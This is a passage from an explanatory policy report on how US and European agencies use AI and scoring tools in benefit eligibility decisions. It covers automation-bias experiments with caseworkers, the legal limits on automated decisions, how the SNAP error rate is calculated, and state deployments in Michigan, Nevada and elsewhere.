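| If the worker did not object | The claim fails on this ground |
| Already tried | Question sent to the worker on March 16, no reply yet; employer not asked |
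| Recommended outcome | None; the file supports neither |

The adjudicator can see at once that the next step is to chase the reply or contact the employer. A separate list of the settled conditions, each with its quotation, would save them from redoing that work. According to Afane and colleagues, people can catch a system's errors if it signals its uncertainty clearly, and naming the missing fact does this better than a confident prediction they have to second-guess.

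Experiments on how people use advice support leaving out the recommendation, although this may seem unhelpful, especially to a busy adjudicator.

### Caseworkers and wrong advice

People can rely too much on a program's advice (automation bias) or dismiss good advice (algorithm aversion). *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) found both among 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food-aid rules. A control group worked alone, and the others saw suggested answers from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set between 53 and 100 percent.

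The control group got 49 percent right, caseworkers with the least accurate chatbots got 57 percent, and those with the most accurate got 76 percent. Caseworkers couldn't tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04.

The researchers also compared caseworkers' answers to 35 questions that some of them had seen with a wrong suggestion. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows how often suggestions must be right to improve accuracy on average.

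| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

On easy questions, a correct suggestion adds 10.4 points and a wrong one subtracts 45.3. If a share q of the suggestions is correct, the average change is 10.4q − 45.3(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 0.81. This threshold is rough because only four questions were easy, but it suggests that a recommendation has to be very accurate to help staff who already know the rules, while a mediocre one can help staff who would otherwise guess. Any recommendation to approve or deny an undetermined file is wrong, so it can only do harm.

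Caseworkers also ignored good advice, getting only 65 percent of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that quotations from policy documents might help staff check answers themselves, but checking takes time and motivation, and about 37 percent of participants failed an attention check. They are more doubtful about warnings, which may also reduce trust in correct answers, and about confidence scores, which may not help when people and models make the same mistakes. For the most consequential questions, such as eligibility, they suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot at all.

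Other groups follow wrong advice less often. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials, compared with 3.9 percent for cadets at the US Military Academy. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them less likely to follow it. The cadets' training didn't seem to make them any more willing to accept correct advice. An agency could likewise have adjudicators record their own view before they see the tool's advice, though this would take some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

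Advice improves decisions in some settings. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial with child-protection workers deciding which reports to investigate. When the workers had access to an algorithm's predictions, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 percent. The workers shifted investigations toward children at greater risk without mechanically following the predictions. The researchers estimate that people and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

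That task was to decide where to look, and a risk estimate naturally helps with that. An eligibility determination has to rest on the facts of one claim, so the result supports using a model to order a queue of referrals more than using one to recommend denials. Agencies can test their own staff the way Gosciak and colleagues did, by attaching deliberately wrong drafts to some old cases and counting how many staff fail to catch.

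### Decisions that the law reserves to people

In the United States, the main restriction is on who employs the decision-maker. The Social Security Act requires states that receive federal money to run unemployment insurance to have personnel standards "on a merit basis", meaning they hire people for their qualifications rather than their connections. The Department of Labor has long read this as requiring state employees hired this way to determine eligibility. The federal food-aid statute has a similar requirement for the staff who certify households for SNAP.

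Congress wrote these rules to prevent patronage, long before language models existed, and they don't specify how much of the work a program may do. According to Afane and colleagues, agencies can either rely on merit staff and miss their deadlines, or automate and risk breaking rules meant to ensure human judgment. A tool that drafts questions, like the one in the Colorado trial, carries less risk because the adjudicator still makes the determination.

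European law restricts automated decisions more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a benefit denial does. National law can authorise automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards, but stricter conditions apply to health data, which makes up much of a disability file.

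Adding a human signature may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make a loan. By the same reasoning, a model's finding of "ineligible" might count as an automated decision if adjudicators almost always sign it.

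Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A vague condition doesn't necessarily create such a margin, because German courts normally treat a vague legal term as having one correct application that they can review in full. Social benefits come under a looser provision, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, which permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. A missing material fact or an unresolved conflict seems to be such a reason.

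The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems used in benefit decisions, though it doesn't require a person to make those decisions. It classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The Act makes an exception for systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks and don't profile people. A tool that only drafts questions might qualify, but one that proposes outcomes probably wouldn't.

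These obligations don't apply to this group of systems until December 2, 2027, because the European Union postponed them from August 2, 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives one reason for the delay. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that developers are supposed to follow, and by October they had published only one of the standards. The GDPR still applies. The amended AI Act, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), states that it doesn't affect the GDPR, apart from two provisions on special uses of personal data.

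Systems already in use before December 2027 get a grace period as long as their design doesn't change significantly. The Act as passed in 2024 set a deadline of August 2, 2030 for those used by public authorities. Replacing the language model could well count as a significant change, in which case an agency that did so would have to meet the full requirements at once.

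## What agencies have deployed and what they disclose

Nearly all the American states that use AI on benefit claims report that a state employee still makes the decision, as the federal staffing rules require. Before that decision, the tools flag files, score them or draft a ruling. Some are scoring programs that use only database fields, and others read documents and transcripts. Most of the published evidence on accuracy concerns the scoring programs.

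| Tool | Input | Output | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, food aid | Fields in the state's database | Flags | 25% of flagged cases had an error |
| Michigan, food aid | Cases awaiting payment | Flags | None |
| Nevada and West Virginia, food aid | Past benefit decisions | Risk scores | None |
| Nevada, unemployment appeals | Hearing transcript, documents, law | Draft ruling | A target of 90%, no result |

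### What the payment error rate leaves out

Much of the recent spending is on SNAP, the food-aid program. The federal government has historically paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of that cost. Lieb (2026) reports in *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* that the charge begins in October 2027 and that nine states already have rates low enough to avoid it. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the national error rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal 2025 and that 35 states could owe money based on that year's figures.

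The sums are large for a state budget. West Virginia will likely owe about $27 million for an error rate of 6.69 percent, according to News From The States (2026). States with especially high error rates can delay paying for up to two years. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* criticises this delay as unfair to states that make fewer mistakes.

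Thorn, Baier and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Risk Assessment in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Accuracy*, a study for the US Department of Agriculture, explain how the rate works. Each month, a state reviews a random sample of the households it is paying, and federal staff recheck some of those reviews. The rate is

(overpayments + underpayments) ÷ total benefits issued.

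The calculation leaves out errors below a small dollar threshold. States also review a sample of denials, but those results go into a separate rate that doesn't affect the bill. If a caseworker pays an eligible household $100 instead of the $200 it is owed, the missing $100 counts as an error, but if the caseworker wrongly denies the household, none of the missing $200 counts.

Suppose a state has 1,000 applications for $200 a month each. The facts are clear in 900 of them, and mistakes large enough to count total $9,000 of the $180,000 paid. The other 100 files are each missing a material fact. Sixty of those households qualify, but the state can't tell which ones from the files.

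| Response to the 100 files | Benefits paid | Counted errors | Error rate | Eligible households refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | $200,000 | $17,000 | 8.5% | 0 |
| Deny all | $180,000 | $9,000 | 5.0% | 60 |
| Ask, then decide | $192,000 | $9,000 | 4.7% | 0 |

Approving everyone would cost the state at least 5 percent of its benefits, or $10,000 a month. Denying everyone would bring the rate below 6 percent, so the state would pay nothing, but 60 eligible households would lose a total of $12,000 a month.

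Asking households gives the lowest rate if they all reply accurately. The incentive to deny therefore comes from the staff time that asking takes. An office with too few staff to chase 100 replies can get under the limit by denying cases without sending any letters, although federal rules require it to help households that cooperate. It is still unclear whether any state has done this.

### Flags from older scoring tools

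States were scoring SNAP cases long before they had language models. Thorn and colleagues surveyed state agencies in 2024 and found that 15 of the 44 that replied used a tool to flag cases at risk of a payment error. Eight of the 15 described their tool as written instructions or a checklist, and only one had used machine learning to develop its tool.

Kansas's checklist originally flagged households of three or four people who received at least $400 in benefits and had more than $400 in earnings or child support. A supervisor then reviewed each flagged case before payment. A checklist like this only identifies the kinds of household whose cases have often contained mistakes. It can't detect a missing pay stub or conflicting letters, so the supervisor has to find any such problems.

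Thorn and colleagues applied three states' criteria to cases that reviewers had already checked, from a year before each tool came into use. The table shows their results, with some percentages calculated from their counts:

| State | Cases flagged | Share of all errors caught | Flagged cases with an error | All cases with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | 6% | 16% | 23% | 8% |
| Missouri | 18% | 32% | 68% | 38% |
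| Rhode Island | 90% | 86% | 46% | 48% |

The Kansas and Missouri tools missed most of the errors, but their flags were much better than a random choice of cases. The Rhode Island tool's flags were not, although USDA's *Understanding Risk Assessment in SNAP Payment Accuracy*, a summary of the study, describes the tool as effective at identifying cases with errors. A tool that flagged 90 percent of cases at random would catch about 90 percent of the errors, slightly more than Rhode Island's did. Rhode Island's tool might still be good at finding the largest errors, since the test counted errors of any size. The test data also lacked rental income, one of the tool's six criteria.

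Wisconsin has published results from actual use. Between April 2022 and December 2024, its tool flagged 18,109 cases, and staff found at least one mistake in 4,541 of them. Some mistakes were trivial, such as a typing error in an address, so fewer than one flag in four led to a corrected payment. The state estimates that the reviews prevented about $400,000 in overpayments and corrected about $300,000 in underpayments. The corrected underpayments are a good argument for such tools, because those households would otherwise have received too little.

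Some evidence also suggests that flagging can lower a state's error rate. Thorn and colleagues compared Minnesota with six agencies that had no tool and estimated that Minnesota's rate fell by 1.4 percentage points after it introduced one. A simpler test of whether the rate had stayed low for long enough found no lasting change. Thorn and colleagues treat both results as exploratory.

### Michigan's case reader

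Michigan's health department now checks SNAP cases before payment with the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant, or MiCARA. It combines AI with fixed rules to flag possible errors and inconsistencies, according to Blake, who draws on an investigation by Rebecca Plevin for the news site Proof News. An eligibility specialist then decides the case. A separate tool reads documents such as pay stubs and enters the figures for a person to verify.

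It is unclear whether MiCARA is a language model. According to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), it runs on Google Vertex AI, a platform for both generative AI and other machine-learning models. The department says it doesn't use "public-facing" generative AI on cases, which leaves open whether it uses a private version.

David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told a state Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that MiCARA had carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and found more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. Blake's account suggests that the total covers all 17,500 reviews, or about $9 each. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* quotes the testimony more fully and ties the total to about 1,500 reviews, or about $100 each. Michigan Public's version is probably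 right, but neither account shows how many of the potential errors staff confirmed or how many were underpayments.

The department has good reasons to want such a tool. Its staff can review only a small number of cases by hand, and catching a mistake before payment keeps a family from having to repay the money later. Uniform checks could also reduce differences between offices. In Kansas, the Legislative Division of Post Audit's *Reviewing Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Error Rates and Benefit Card Transactions* traced the state's errors to staff turnover, complicated rules and inconsistent verification.

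Michigan also has a lot of money at stake. The State of Michigan (2025) reported an error rate of 9.53 percent for fiscal 2024 and estimated that the new law would cost the state's economy $415 million. The same statement said that payment errors are mostly unintentional and do not indicate fraud, yet Knezek told senators that the tool helps staff target the cases "most likely for fraud". Michigan has reason to distinguish errors from fraud because MiDAS, its earlier unemployment system, treated ordinary discrepancies as fraud.

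State officials haven't disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case that has nothing wrong with it. A false flag wastes a few minutes if the specialist checks the file and moves on. But if the specialist writes to the household for proof and the letter gets lost, the flag can lead to a wrongful denial, which isn't counted in the payment error rate.

In its July letter *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan requested records of any error rates on applications with incomplete or unusual documents and on those from people with limited English. It also asked how many of the reviewed applications ended in approval, denial or a recalculated benefit.

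Agencies are also asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. As with referrals, a flag that lists the two conflicting documents is far more useful than one labeled "high risk", which may make an ordinary file look suspicious.

The ACLU also wants to know whether the state obtained federal approval. According to its letter, federal guidance from February 2025 requires a state to get review and approval before using machine learning to assess SNAP benefits. The state must explain how the tool will affect access to the program and how someone could audit its individual actions for an appeal. Michigan tells applicants that it may verify their information through "data matching and review processes", which few people would take to mean AI.

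Michele Gilman, a law professor who has written about MiDAS, told Michigan Advance that states often introduce such tools without adequate testing. She accepts that technology can help staff, as long as reviewers understand its limits and the agency takes responsibility for its mistakes.

### Risk scores in Nevada and West Virginia

Nevada has spent about $1 million on software from SAS, a data-analysis company, that scores the state's SNAP decisions each month by the likelihood of an error and the money at risk. Caseworkers review the highest-scoring decisions first. SAS reports that they found $130,000 in monthly overpayments during the first two months, but gives no figure for underpayments or for flagged decisions that turned out to be correct.

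Blake reports that the state has said the software hasn't caused any wrongful denials or delays. But a wrongful denial often comes to light only if the household appeals, so auditors would have to re-examine a sample of the denied cases to know whether any were wrongful.

West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same software and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. The state's error rate is only 0.69 points above the 6 percent limit, so a modest improvement could save it $27 million a year. SAS estimates Nevada's possible penalty at $52 million. With that much money at stake, the software could be worth buying for a state even if most of its flags were wrong. Households wouldn't share in the savings, and they would bear much of the burden of the false flags.

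SAS also expects its model to get better at distinguishing accidental errors from deliberate fraud as it receives more data. Gilman objects that real fraud is rare, which leaves developers with few reliable examples and leads to many false accusations. A database records the same wrong income figure whether the applicant misread the form or lied.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to assign risk scores to applications for childcare benefit. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they received no explanation of the scores. The model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and the country's data-protection regulator later fined the authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

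Officials also demanded full repayment from many parents over small gaps in their paperwork, such as a missing signature. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The harsh repayment rules would have hurt families even without a model, but the scores helped determine which families came under suspicion. An official who saw only a high score could not tell whether it reflected a problem in the file or the applicant's nationality.

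### Nevada's draft rulings on appeals

Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals comes closest to the models discussed in earlier sections. An official called a referee hears both sides of an appeal. The tool then takes the transcript and documents, finds the relevant law, and drafts a ruling for the referee to check and sign. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes it as a retrieval system that runs on Google's platform and searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals.

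Nevada turned to AI to help clear a backlog of unemployment appeals. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) reports that weekly claims rose from 20,000 to 200,000 during the pandemic and that more than 40,000 appeals piled up. Carl Stanfield, the agency's chief information officer, said the state couldn't simply hire more people because referees need specialised legal knowledge. According to the article, the AI tool was already in use, had made the process four times faster and had helped clear the backlog.

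A later report contradicts much of this. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that in early 2026 the agency was still preparing to introduce the tool because its accuracy had fallen short, and that the backlog had already subsided. The tool may have been on trial in 2025, but it seems unlikely to have done much to clear the backlog.

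The tool may also save less time than first expected. Stanfield expected referees to spend three to five minutes checking a draft, but an agency spokesperson later estimated 10 to 30. The tool takes five minutes to produce the draft, so by the later estimate an appeal would take 15 to 35 minutes. That would save a lot of time on a complicated case that takes hours, but a simple case can take only 10 minutes without AI.

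Nevada's contract with Google requires at least 90 percent of the rulings to be correct, as judged by staff, and the agency wants to do slightly better. Neither report gives a measured result to compare with this target. The UK Home Office did publish the share of AI asylum summaries that its specialists rejected. If Nevada's tool just met its target, referees would have to catch 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000.

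Referees may be better placed to catch the tool's errors than the Los Angeles caseworkers who followed wrong suggestions, because a referee has heard the witnesses. But Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, warns that reviewers could trust the tool too much. State senator Skip Daly fears they will come to rely on it as they get used to it.

In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law, and it didn't gather information from all the documents in an appeal. The agency says it has fixed both faults. The second would be harder for a referee to notice, because a draft that ignores a worker's text message can still read well and cite the right statute.

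Neither report describes what the tool does when the hearing left a fact unknown. If nobody asked whether the worker objected to a pay cut, the transcript won't contain the answer, but the tool still has to produce a ruling. The safest output would be a note that the record doesn't settle the point. The referee could then consider reopening the hearing or apply the burden of proof openly.

State senator Dina Neal objects that people can't opt out of having the tool process their appeals. Requiring consent would give them some control, but someone who has waited weeks for income may agree to anything that promises a faster decision. Sending them the draft and the referee's changes would probably be more useful, because they could see what the tool had relied on if they appealed again.

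### Chatbots, forms and automatic decisions

Other states are using AI earlier in the process. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. This could be a good use for a language model, since the Colorado researchers suggested asking for missing facts while the applicant is still filling in the form. Some states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility. A wrong answer could stop an eligible person from applying, leaving no case file to review.

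Florida lawmakers have approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce SNAP errors. Seven members of Congress objected to spending the money on what they called "relatively unproven" technology. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) also describes the systems states are buying as untested.

Kansas may go further than the others. *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's rebuilt unemployment system handles "auto-adjudication" and leaves staff the cases that need human judgment. The article also reports shorter training times and constant availability, but it doesn't explain which claims the system decides or how it identifies cases that need judgment. An undisputed layoff with complete wage records is a reasonable candidate for automation, but the results would depend on whether the system can distinguish such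 a claim from one that only appears complete.

Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of home care, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. Some of the states that Thorn and colleagues interviewed had a milder version of this problem. They wanted to know more about their contractors' specifications so they could check them against SNAP policy.

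### Medicaid's work requirements

Medicaid's work requirements will be the largest new test. States must start applying them by January 2027, and must also check who is exempt and recheck eligibility at least twice a year. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout—If Deployed Carefully* (2026) reports that six state agencies have committed to using AI for this and 21 more are considering it. It summarises an article by the health-policy researchers Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, who think AI could help if states limit it to the tasks it does well.

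Some exemptions depend on facts that a computer can look up, such as the unemployment rate in a person's county or their enrollment in part of Medicare. Mello and Nagireddy consider these suitable for automation. They also think language models could be used to extract specific facts from scanned payslips and clinicians' handwritten notes, as long as uncertain cases go to a person.

The exemption for "medical frailty" is much harder. It covers people with "serious or complex" conditions, disabilities, substance use disorders and other health problems that "significantly impair" their ability to work or volunteer. If a doctor's note reads "chronic back pain, avoid heavy lifting", a model can extract the diagnosis and the advice, but the note doesn't show whether the person could do a desk job for 80 hours a month. The doctor might know, but someone would still have to decide whether the impairment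 is significant. Mello and Nagireddy consider such judgments riskier to assign to AI.

The exemption for people who care for a disabled relative may also depend on personal statements, since much family care leaves no payroll record. A model that treated a missing record as proof that someone provides no care would reject many of the people the exemption is meant to protect.

Mello and Nagireddy suggest that AI could approve clear cases automatically and free staff for the complicated ones. If the system can approve but can't deny, a missing fact in a file leads to human review instead of a loss of coverage. It could still approve ineligible people, and states face possible federal enforcement for keeping them enrolled. Mello and Nagireddy expect that states using predictive tools will have to choose which mistake they most want to avoid.

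Under the cost rule and the costs used in the previous section, the agency approved anyone whose probability of qualifying was above 0.5. If fear of federal action doubled the cost of a wrongful approval, that threshold would rise to 0.75. Claimants with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.75 would then have to wait for a caseworker, even though their files had not changed.

Mello and Nagireddy also want more competition among suppliers. Thirty states plan to keep their current suppliers, citing time pressure, untested products and cost. Sixteen of these states use a company whose earlier Medicaid systems made enough errors to prompt complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. Changing suppliers a few months before the deadline is also risky, so a state might reasonably keep its current supplier for now and insist on publishing that supplier's error rates.

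Amanda Renteria, who heads the civic-technology group Code for America, advises states to try a system in a few small counties first and to watch for sharp drops in the number of eligible people. A drop is harder to interpret when the rules are also becoming stricter, because some people will lose coverage correctly. To distinguish correct denials from wrongful ones, a state would have to contact a random sample of people who lost coverage and find out whether those with a missing document or unanswered letter qualified for an exemption.
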